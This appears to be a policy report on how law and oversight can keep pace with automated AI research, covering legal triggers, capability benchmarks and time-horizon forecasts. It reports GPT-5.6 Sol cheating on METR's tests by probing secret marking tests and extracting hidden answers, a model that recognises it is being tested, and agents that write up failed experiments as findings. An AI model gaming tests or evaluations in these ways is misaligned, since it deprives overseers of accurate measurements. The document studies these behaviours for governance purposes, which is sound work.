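Legal scholars call the tendency of law to lag behind technology the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Gary Marchant, a law professor, argues that it arises because much law is written as if technology stood still, and because legislatures, agencies and courts are becoming slower to adjust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an AI example. Some rules depend on how much computation a developer uses to train a model, but developers have learned to improve models by using more computation when they run them. These rules can therefore become somewhat less effective even if everyone follows them.

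Lyria Bennett Moses's *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) distinguishes four legal problems that new technology can cause: a new rule may be needed, courts may be unsure how an existing rule applies, an existing rule may cover too much or too little, or it may no longer serve its purpose. Only the need for a new rule necessarily takes as long as a legislature needs to act. A regulator can often resolve uncertainty about an existing rule by publishing guidance.

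*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, describes a problem that faster lawmaking alone would not solve. Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily, but they do not know which harms will matter. Collingridge's example is an early British commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time the harms are clear, other industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would help much and advised decision-makers to prefer choices that would be easy to correct later.

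One way to follow this advice is to set a trigger, where lawmakers choose the measure while control is still easy but wait for evidence before using it. The milestone must then come before the technology becomes entrenched, which may be happening quickly in AI companies. According to an article in the National Law Review, one developer's own count found that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company added by May 2026. A rule that required people to write most of the code again would be far more disruptive now than two years earlier.

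### Ways to shorten the response

Legislators can save the most time by granting powers in advance. GovAI recommends that governments monitor high-stakes AI research and create a way to shut it down before they need one. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or stop an AI system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the department would write rules within 90 days of enactment, and companies would report serious incidents within 15 days. Once the rules existed, a response might take a few weeks. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it was still in committee four months later.

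The bill also illustrates the risk of writing legal powers in response to a recent event. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the case that prompted it. It could also fail to cover a company that uses a powerful model only for its own research.

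An automatic default removes the need for an official to act. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid training any model with more than 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). After enactment the response time would be zero, and companies, not the public, would bear any delay in writing the rules. But a government that disliked AI could keep the ban in place by leaving the department unstaffed. A milder default would be a waiting period before a company may deploy a model. In either form, a false alarm does more harm because nobody has to review the case before the measure begins.

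Sunset clauses end a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. They make it easier to agree to an early response, because a mistaken law will expire by default, but they do not make the response itself faster. The EU gave the Commission the power to adopt delegated acts under the AI Act for five years, and that power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. A sunset clause can also remove a useful law by accident. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share data about attacks, lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. Congress restored it about six weeks later.

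Powers granted in advance suit a danger that officials can recognise when they see it, and automatic defaults suit one that leaves no time for a decision. A sunset clause makes most sense where lawmakers doubt the rule itself. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns robots, proposes triggers with thresholds that regulators can revise, and recommends piloting them in particular sectors first. The same approach would help with AI research, since nobody yet knows the right threshold for most of the milestones.

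### Whether slowness is useful

Some people argue that slow lawmaking screens out bad rules, and the EU AI Act supports this argument. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their use and had no regime for general-purpose models. Legislators added one during the negotiations, after ChatGPT had shown how widely people would use such models. If the EU had passed the proposal within a year, as California did with SB 53, the law would have lacked the part that now matters most for frontier developers. The export controls on Fable also support the argument, since a government that had spent a week on the evidence might not have issued them.

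However, much of the delay involves no scrutiny. Congress ran out of time in September because of an election, and Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. These delays hold up good and bad rules alike. Illinois legislators took less than four months and still produced a law with an audit requirement that the other two states' laws lack.

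Legislators can also do the screening before the trigger. They can hold hearings, consult companies and debate the wording for a year while the milestone is still distant, then let the measure start within days once it is reached. This works if they can roughly foresee which measure they will need, as they probably can for a reporting duty or an outside review. For a halt to training, they would have to decide in advance how to tell when it should end. Neither OpenAI's pauses nor the order against Anthropic had a public condition for ending.

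## Testing research ability before a model is used

A policy response that takes months has to start from an early milestone, and capability tests are the earliest available. To use a test as a trigger, an evaluator has to choose tasks that represent AI research, measure how well skilled people do on them, elicit the model's best performance, score it, and compare the score with a threshold. The evaluator's choices at these steps can determine whether a model passes.

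### Tasks and human baselines

No test can cover all of AI research, so designers choose a part of it that they can score. RE-Bench consists of seven research-engineering problems in machine learning. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes RE-Bench's purpose as comparing human experts with AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps) under the same kind of time limit.

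CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can rerun a published study. In its hardest version, the agent receives the study's code and data without instructions for running them, and must install the right software, run the analysis and answer questions about the results. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent the text of one of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, without the original code, and the agent must write everything needed to reproduce the findings. Anthropic gives each new model a narrower task, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks.

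The choice of tasks limits what a pass shows. CORE-Bench takes its papers from a website that hosts working code, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) argues that this favours studies already known to be reproducible. In some fields, more than half of attempts to reproduce a result fail even with the original code and data, so an agent with full marks on CORE-Bench might still struggle with an ordinary paper.

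A human baseline lets readers interpret a model's score in terms of human labour. Starace and colleagues recruited machine-learning PhDs to attempt three of the PaperBench papers. After 48 hours, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1 on the same papers. For Anthropic's task, a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. Such baselines are expensive, which is why the PaperBench comparison covers only three papers. A regulator who wanted a baseline for month-long projects would have to start collecting it long before the test.

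### Drawing out a model's best performance

A model's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, instructions and a record of its work. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of CORE-Bench with several scaffolds. At the same reasoning setting, the model scored 51.3% with the scaffold built for the benchmark and 94.9% with OpenAI's own coding tool. If a policy trigger required 90%, the model would have met it only with the coding tool.

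Evaluators cannot solve this by agreeing on one good scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%, the best result of all, with the same scaffold that limited GPT-5.4 to 51.3%. Evaluators therefore have to try several scaffolds and report the highest score, which is still only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Outside evaluators also depend on what the company lets them test. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version of the model and its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Kirgis and colleagues did not have comparable access to Anthropic's strongest public model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. A government that tested only public versions could badly underestimate the models available to a company's own staff.

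### Scores and thresholds

PaperBench has the most elaborate grading. Starace and colleagues worked with an author of each paper to divide its findings into a tree of requirements, each marked as met or not met. There are 8,316 requirements across the 20 papers. An AI judge does the grading because a human expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt. Measured against human graders, the judge had an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. That is probably good enough for an average over thousands of requirements, but a result close to a threshold could still be disputed.

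When PaperBench launched in April 2025, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. Companies have since replaced every model in that comparison, so the launch scores no longer show how much room for improvement remains. Models have already saturated CORE-Bench, fifteen months after reproducing about 20% of its results in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. On the corrected version of CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found that one agent scored 100% and four others tied at 97.4%.

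Anthropic's training-code task moved just as quickly. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. By July the gains on this version had levelled off, and in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document that accompanied the model's release, Anthropic added a harder version that starts from code already optimised. The card gives these results, with the human effort that each mark represents:

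| Task | Mark and human effort | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up training code, easy | 4×, 4–8 hours | 51× | 70× | 69× |
| Speed up training code, hard | 4×, 4–8 hours | not run | 8× | 14× |
| Speed up a kernel, a small computing routine | 300×, 40 hours | 372× | 431× | 449× |
| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | under 5.3, 40 hours | 4.78 | 4.51 | 5.68 |
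| Write a compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 90%, 40 hours | 70% | 85% | 81% |

The speed-ups are much less impressive than they look. Anthropic warns that they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and do not carry over to real training runs. Opus 5 achieved a 69× speed-up on the easy version and 14× on the hard one, although its skill was the same in both.

In the forecasting row, Opus 5, the newest of the three models, missed a mark that both earlier ones had met. A trigger tied to that task would have taken effect with Opus 4.7 and lapsed with Opus 5, even though Anthropic ranked Opus 5 level with Mythos 5 overall. A rule therefore has to state whether a company that has met the condition stays bound when a later model does not meet it.

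Anthropic originally used this suite to rule out danger, because a model that failed the tasks probably lacked the skills to accelerate research much. Passing the tasks did not show that a model could do so. Once Opus 5 had beaten the human mark on all but two tasks, Anthropic could no longer use the suite this way and stopped relying on it. It based its decision instead on its staff's experience of the model and on measurements of the company's research pace.

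This leaves outsiders without a number to check. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data on each model and then decides by feel. On the biological tests, thezvi asks how much higher the results would have had to be to change the verdict. A government could set a threshold in law, but the tests may become too easy for new models within a year.

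### When a test can run

A company can test a model during training, using a saved snapshot, after training but before its own staff use the model, and before public release. Only tests at the first two points can give early warning of research automation, because by the time of release the company may already have used the model in its research for weeks.

For example, Anthropic ran the research tests on an earlier snapshot of Opus 5, but its most important evidence was that researchers had used the model extensively in their daily work and did not find it close to replacing them. That is better evidence than any benchmark, but a company can collect it only after internal deployment has begun.

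By the time a company releases a model, it may already have moved on to a better one. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that three outside organisations, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. But thezvi notes that METR's estimate that month of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research concerned a different, internal model, so a regulator who relied on pre-release tests would have been looking at the wrong model.

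Anthropic shows the clearest signs of checking models before internal use. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on a review process that comes before internal deployment. According to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, the company has since added a trial rule that bars anyone from using a new frontier model for research into more powerful models during the first 14 days after training. Safety research is exempt.

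OpenAI's framework calls for a review before each new stage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a full suite of "predeployment" evaluations, but OpenAI's researchers may already have been using the model when those tests were run. Google DeepMind's framework covers large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. An outsider would need the dates of the tests and of first internal use to know which came first at either company.

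Fourteen days is enough for some tests but not others. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested worked for six days, so a similar run would fit if the tasks and graders were ready beforehand. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's data would not fit. Two weeks also makes little difference to a government that needs six months to act, so for that government the rule helps mainly by guaranteeing that the model is tested before it can speed up work on its successor.

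Evaluators can gain more time by assessing future models in advance. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks through automated research. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR therefore mainly had to check that the model was an incremental step. It found that it was, with a time horizon of about two hours and 42 minutes. This approach works while each model resembles the last, but it would be least reliable if progress suddenly accelerated, when a regulator would most need it.

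### How tests fail as triggers

When agents saturate a benchmark, their high scores can hide flaws in the test. Nadgir and colleagues read the logs of high-scoring agents on the hardest version of CORE-Bench and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. In some cases, an agent could read the answer in a file left in the folder. Weaker agents had seldom got far enough to reveal these flaws, so they came to light only when the results began to matter. The corrected version has only 39 tasks, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 91%.

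Long tasks are scarce because writing them and having people attempt them takes a long time. METR's suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take a person between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Once a model can do tasks that take a person most of a day, its measured time horizon depends on a handful of the longest tasks, and a few unusual results can change it a lot.

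GPT-5.6 Sol produced a great many unusual results. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it caught Sol at this more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret marking tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR computed the 50% time horizon in three ways:

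| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

If a law had required an outside review once a model reached a time horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week, Sol would have fallen below the threshold under METR's usual method and passed it under both alternatives. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, a model's horizon would take roughly a year and a half to grow that much.

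None of the three methods is obviously right. Counting every theft of an answer as a failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to work the answer out. Counting thefts as successes credits the model with research skills it never showed. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It instead relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but cautions readers against treating the arrangement as formal oversight.

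A rule based on time horizons should therefore specify in advance how to treat cheating. One option is to compute both extremes, act if both exceed the threshold, and require other evidence if only one does. That rule would have required further examination of Sol, which is close to what METR did. METR points out that cheating also varies with the instructions, so a regulator would need to fix the wording of the tasks as well.

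Some models also recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models.

### Engineering and open-ended research

All of these tests set the goal and the marking scheme in advance, but researchers often have to work out for themselves what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues tried to test this part of the job. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for experiments and full access to the web. It could not look up the findings because the papers were not public. The original authors then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers, a method that Kirgis and colleagues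 call a shadow evaluation.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although the researchers had to patch one bug in the scaffold. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The authors nonetheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas sensible and much like their own, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments and then wrote up the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the human authors made later, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget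 unspent.

The team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, in case the first setup had caused the problems. Sol used real data where the first agent had relied mostly on artificial examples, but it still ran underpowered experiments and contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days.

The graders assessed only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and had already chosen their own ways of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, the scores were so low that bias seems unlikely to explain them. It is less clear how much the missing skill matters.

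Anthropic's evidence seems at first to point the other way. In April 2026 it gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's best was closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic calls the project open-ended because the agents designed every experiment, but Kirgis and colleagues class it among tests with automatic marking because the agents had a score to raise. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

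The two experiments are compatible if agents do well when given a measurable goal but badly when they have to judge the quality of their own work. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from the first kind of work, a cycle of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, an agent that could never write an acceptable conference paper might still speed up a company's research a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues concede that open-ended research may not be on the critical path.

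Anthropic has tried to test judgment more directly. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had made a poor choice, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the tested model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. It preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time on a separate set of moments where the researcher had chosen well. The trend is useful, but a company using this test would be relying on one of its own models to grade another.

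Newer benchmarks are also moving towards real work. *ARE-bench* (2026) draws on researchers' actual sessions and workspaces, and *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends paper reproduction to other sciences.

### Early passes and missed accelerations

Companies' tests have mostly erred by passing models too early. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Claude passed the level a human reaches in four to eight hours on the training-code task. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace. Zinner reports that Anthropic declared its threshold met on 10 November. A trigger based on the task would have fired seven to eighteen months earlier.

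Seven months might have been too little notice for a government that needed a year to prepare. But if a government had halted training in April because of the early alarm, the company would have lost months of work while its staff were still far from replaceable.

A test of open-ended research could err in the opposite direction. Two leading models failed one in the summer of 2026, yet by November METR had found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, ETV Bharat reports. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If a regulator had been waiting for an agent to produce a publishable paper, the test would not have alerted it while the pace roughly doubled. The comparison is imperfect because Kirgis and colleagues could not test the models that Anthropic was using internally.

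False alarms, in which a model passes the test but does not speed up research, are more common than missed accelerations. They also do less harm if the trigger starts something modest, such as a duty to report or to admit an outside evaluator, whereas regulators cannot recover the warning time lost to a missed acceleration. But an easy test can act as a trigger only once, so a regulator has to pay for harder tasks and new human baselines while some models still fail the old ones.

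## Forecasting when a threshold will be crossed

An evaluator can confirm that a model has reached a threshold only after a company has built it. A government that needs months to respond would like to know in advance when a model will reach the threshold. Forecasters usually estimate this by extrapolating a trend.

### From a trend to a date

The method has five steps:

1. Pick a measure that has grown steadily for years.
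2. Fit a trend to its past values. If growth is exponential, the values lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope gives the doubling time.
3. Fix the threshold in the same units as the measure.
4. Solve for the date on which the trend reaches the threshold.
5. Repeat the calculation across the plausible range of each input and report a range of dates.

For exponential growth, the fourth step is one line:

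crossing date = date of current value + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the current value and the threshold.

Forecasters of research automation often use the time horizon that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success on a task from the time a human expert needs to complete it. The 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

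Anthropic reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A threshold of one working month, or 167 hours, for example, is 10.4 times the 16-hour figure, or 3.4 doublings away. The table gives the waiting time from April 2026 for this threshold and for a working year, at three doubling times. METR measured a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for its whole series since 2019, and several recent estimates are close to four months.

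| Threshold | Doublings | 89 days | Four months | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months, February 2027 | 13.5 months, May 2027 | 22 months, January 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months, December 2027 | 28 months, August 2028 | 45 months, January 2030 |

Anthropic makes a similar forecast, that AI systems could do tasks that take a person weeks in 2027 if the trend holds.

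The current time horizon is uncertain too. With a four-month doubling time, a model at the bottom of METR's interval is 17 months from the working-month threshold, and a model at the top is six months away. If the top is right, some model should have crossed the threshold in October 2026. Combining the longest horizon with the fastest trend gives five months, and combining the shortest with the slowest gives 28. The two estimates are unlikely to err in the same direction, so analysts usually draw thousands of random combinations and report the range that contains most of the results.

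That range would still leave out some errors. Sixteen hours is a lower bound, so the dates in the table are too late if the true value is higher. The treatment of cheating matters even more, because GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed the working-month threshold by June 2026 if METR had counted its cheating as success.

A forecast should also not start from a single impressive model. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one data point barely changes the best estimate of a trend, and that Mythos Preview might have been a fluke or the product of an unusually large training run. Starting from the fitted line avoids most of this problem.

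METR has since updated its scale in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. A new forecast should start from the newest model and its release date, but the arithmetic stays the same.

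### Disputes about the doubling time

Estimates of the doubling time depend on the tasks as well as the models. When METR (2026) changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the fitted trend steeper. That revision alone brings the forecast date for the working-month threshold forward by more than two months.

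The way people analyse the data seems to matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation to allow for errors in the human completion times, some of which are estimates because nobody finished the task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the crossing date by about five months at a four-month doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

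Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard as 30-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

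This could make the trend since 2024 look too fast, because models crossed the easy stretch in that period. By Anthropic's rounded figures, the horizon of its models rose from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, or 4.5 doublings, and then to 12 hours in the following year, or three doublings. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the two years would look almost alike if the middle figure were one hour.

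Other forecasters expect doublings to get faster. Todd reports the argument that a model able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months. A commenter on the post objected that junior developers who can finish a feature in a few weeks still cannot run a project lasting years. The dispute matters most for forecasts of distant thresholds. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, models would reach a time horizon of one working month after 12 months instead of 13.5, and one working year after 21 months instead of 28. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 40 months.

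Anthropic concedes that its exponential trends may be S-curves, which flatten as returns diminish or chips and electricity run short. It considers this unlikely because none of its measures has started to bend. That evidence supports only short forecasts, since an S-curve looks exponential until it approaches the bend.

### The threshold matters as much as the trend

In the table, the working-month threshold is crossed 12 months earlier at the fastest doubling time than at the slowest. At a four-month doubling time, choosing a working year instead of a working month delays the date by 14 months. Requiring 80% success would also delay it by two doublings, or eight months at the same doubling time, because Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about four hours.

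Forecasters have no agreed way to choose the threshold. The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon this would require from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and his median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. On a plain exponential, the lower threshold removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new doubling time. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded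 to an automated coder, and they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

The largest disagreement is about whether benchmark hours resemble hours of real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released on their own research. At 80% success, AI completed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for flawed instructions and tools. Forecasts extrapolated from benchmark scores gave task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap exists because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, while a specialist may be up to ten times faster.

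If a threshold referred to real research tasks, a 33-fold gap would add about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. The delay could be longer, because Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. METR's November update also points to a gap in research judgment. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

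### What forecasters expect and how well they have done

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates are now among the earliest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also estimate a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

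Other forecasters are more cautious. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift the date greatly. On Metaculus, a website that pools the public's forecasts, the median dates in July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding forecasting record) in 2047.

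Different definitions explain some of this spread. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than automating AI research. That definition is closer to the white-collar milestone, but the two groups' forecasts still differ by about two decades on that comparison. The Metaculus and institute figures also predate METR's November report, which led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecast.

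In 2026, forecasters who had made numerical predictions mostly underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a January prediction that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The best model in January had a horizon of about five hours, which would have grown to nearly 40 by December if it had doubled every four months. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative.

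Forecasts of acceleration were further off. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues derive a speed-up of about 1.7 times from METR's report. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Both forecasts are being compared with an estimate, and METR cautions that much of its redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

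Some earlier forecasts were too high. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. A commenter pointed out that the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027* showed four hours by the end of that year. The line looked badly wrong in August, but Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than forecast. Before METR had tested Mythos Preview, Todd predicted a 50% horizon of around 40 hours and an 80% horizon of about six. The first is inside METR's interval, and the second was about 50% too high.

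These results don't show that anyone can forecast when research will be automated, because most of the checks cover only the next value on a benchmark a few months ahead. METR once forecast, in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, that AI would match researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade", and it is too early to check that forecast.

### A forecast as a legal trigger

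A legislature could write a rule that takes effect when the forecast date is less than a given time away. For the exponential case, this is the same as setting a lower threshold on the measured value:

value at which to act = threshold ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

With a working-month threshold, a six-month lead and a four-month doubling time, the government would act when a model reached 59 hours. A law could name 59 hours and avoid forecasts, but if the doubling time fell to two months, that fixed threshold would give only three months' notice. The forecast rule would instead take effect at 21 hours and give the full six months. The forecast is therefore useful when progress may speed up, provided that somebody detects the new doubling time soon enough to use it.

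Tying a trigger to a forecast makes it less certain when a measure must start. Suppose a law had required a measure to start once the forecast date was less than a year away. In April 2026, the forecast time until AI reached a time horizon of one working month was 10 months at METR's 89-day doubling time, 13.5 months at a four-month doubling time and 22 months at a 196-day doubling time. A regulator could have cited a published estimate to justify starting the measure, while a company cited another to justify waiting. A court would have had no obvious way to choose between them.

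A legislature could prevent much of that argument by writing the method into the law. The law would have to specify the task suite, the success rate, the years of data, how to treat cheating, and whether to use the median date or an earlier one. If a missed alarm would be much worse than a false one, the law could use the early end of the range, the date by which forecasters put the chance that a model has crossed the threshold at 10%. For the working-month threshold, this would move the date from May 2027 towards October 2026.

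The AI Futures Project's forecast dates rest partly on judgment, and they moved by more than a year between January and April 2026 and again between August and November. A measure tied to them could start, lapse and start again within a year. A rule could avoid this by requiring two successive forecasts to agree, though this would shorten the lead time.

The choice of forecaster is as contentious as the method. AI companies have the best data, and Anthropic already relied on expected models when it declared its own threshold met. But a company has an obvious interest in the date. Outside groups have less data and sometimes interests of their own. The post containing Lifland and colleagues' forecast also calls for a pause, which a company would surely cite if it challenged the forecast in court. METR has had unusual access to Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly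 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that this access is at the company's discretion and that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR also warns that it may measure some models late or skip them, so a law that relied on its figures could lack a current value.

A public body with a legal right to company data would be a better choice. It could apply the published formula on a fixed schedule and invite outside forecasters to challenge the result. Companies might accept part of this, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that AI developers should be required to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Even then, a forecast is a better reason to prepare a measure, by drafting an order or hiring inspectors, than to stop a company's work, because officials can abandon preparations with little loss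 if the forecast date moves later.

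## Seeing how models are used inside AI companies

A public body that forecast research automation on a fixed schedule would still need to know which models exist. Companies often use a model internally for weeks or months before outsiders hear of it, so it can help build its successor while the public knows only about the previous generation. This delay matters more as research gets faster. If a company takes a year between generations, a two-month delay covers a sixth of the cycle, but if it takes four months, the same delay covers half. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that generations could come closer together even as a company's lead over the people assessing its risks grows.

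Anthropic's models in 2026 show how long the gap can be. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that a data leak had revealed Mythos while Anthropic was already testing it with early customers. In August Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, called Model 2. Staff used it heavily for coding, data generation and work by AI agents, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In November METR's report revealed two more models.

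| Model | Training finished | Public learned of it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
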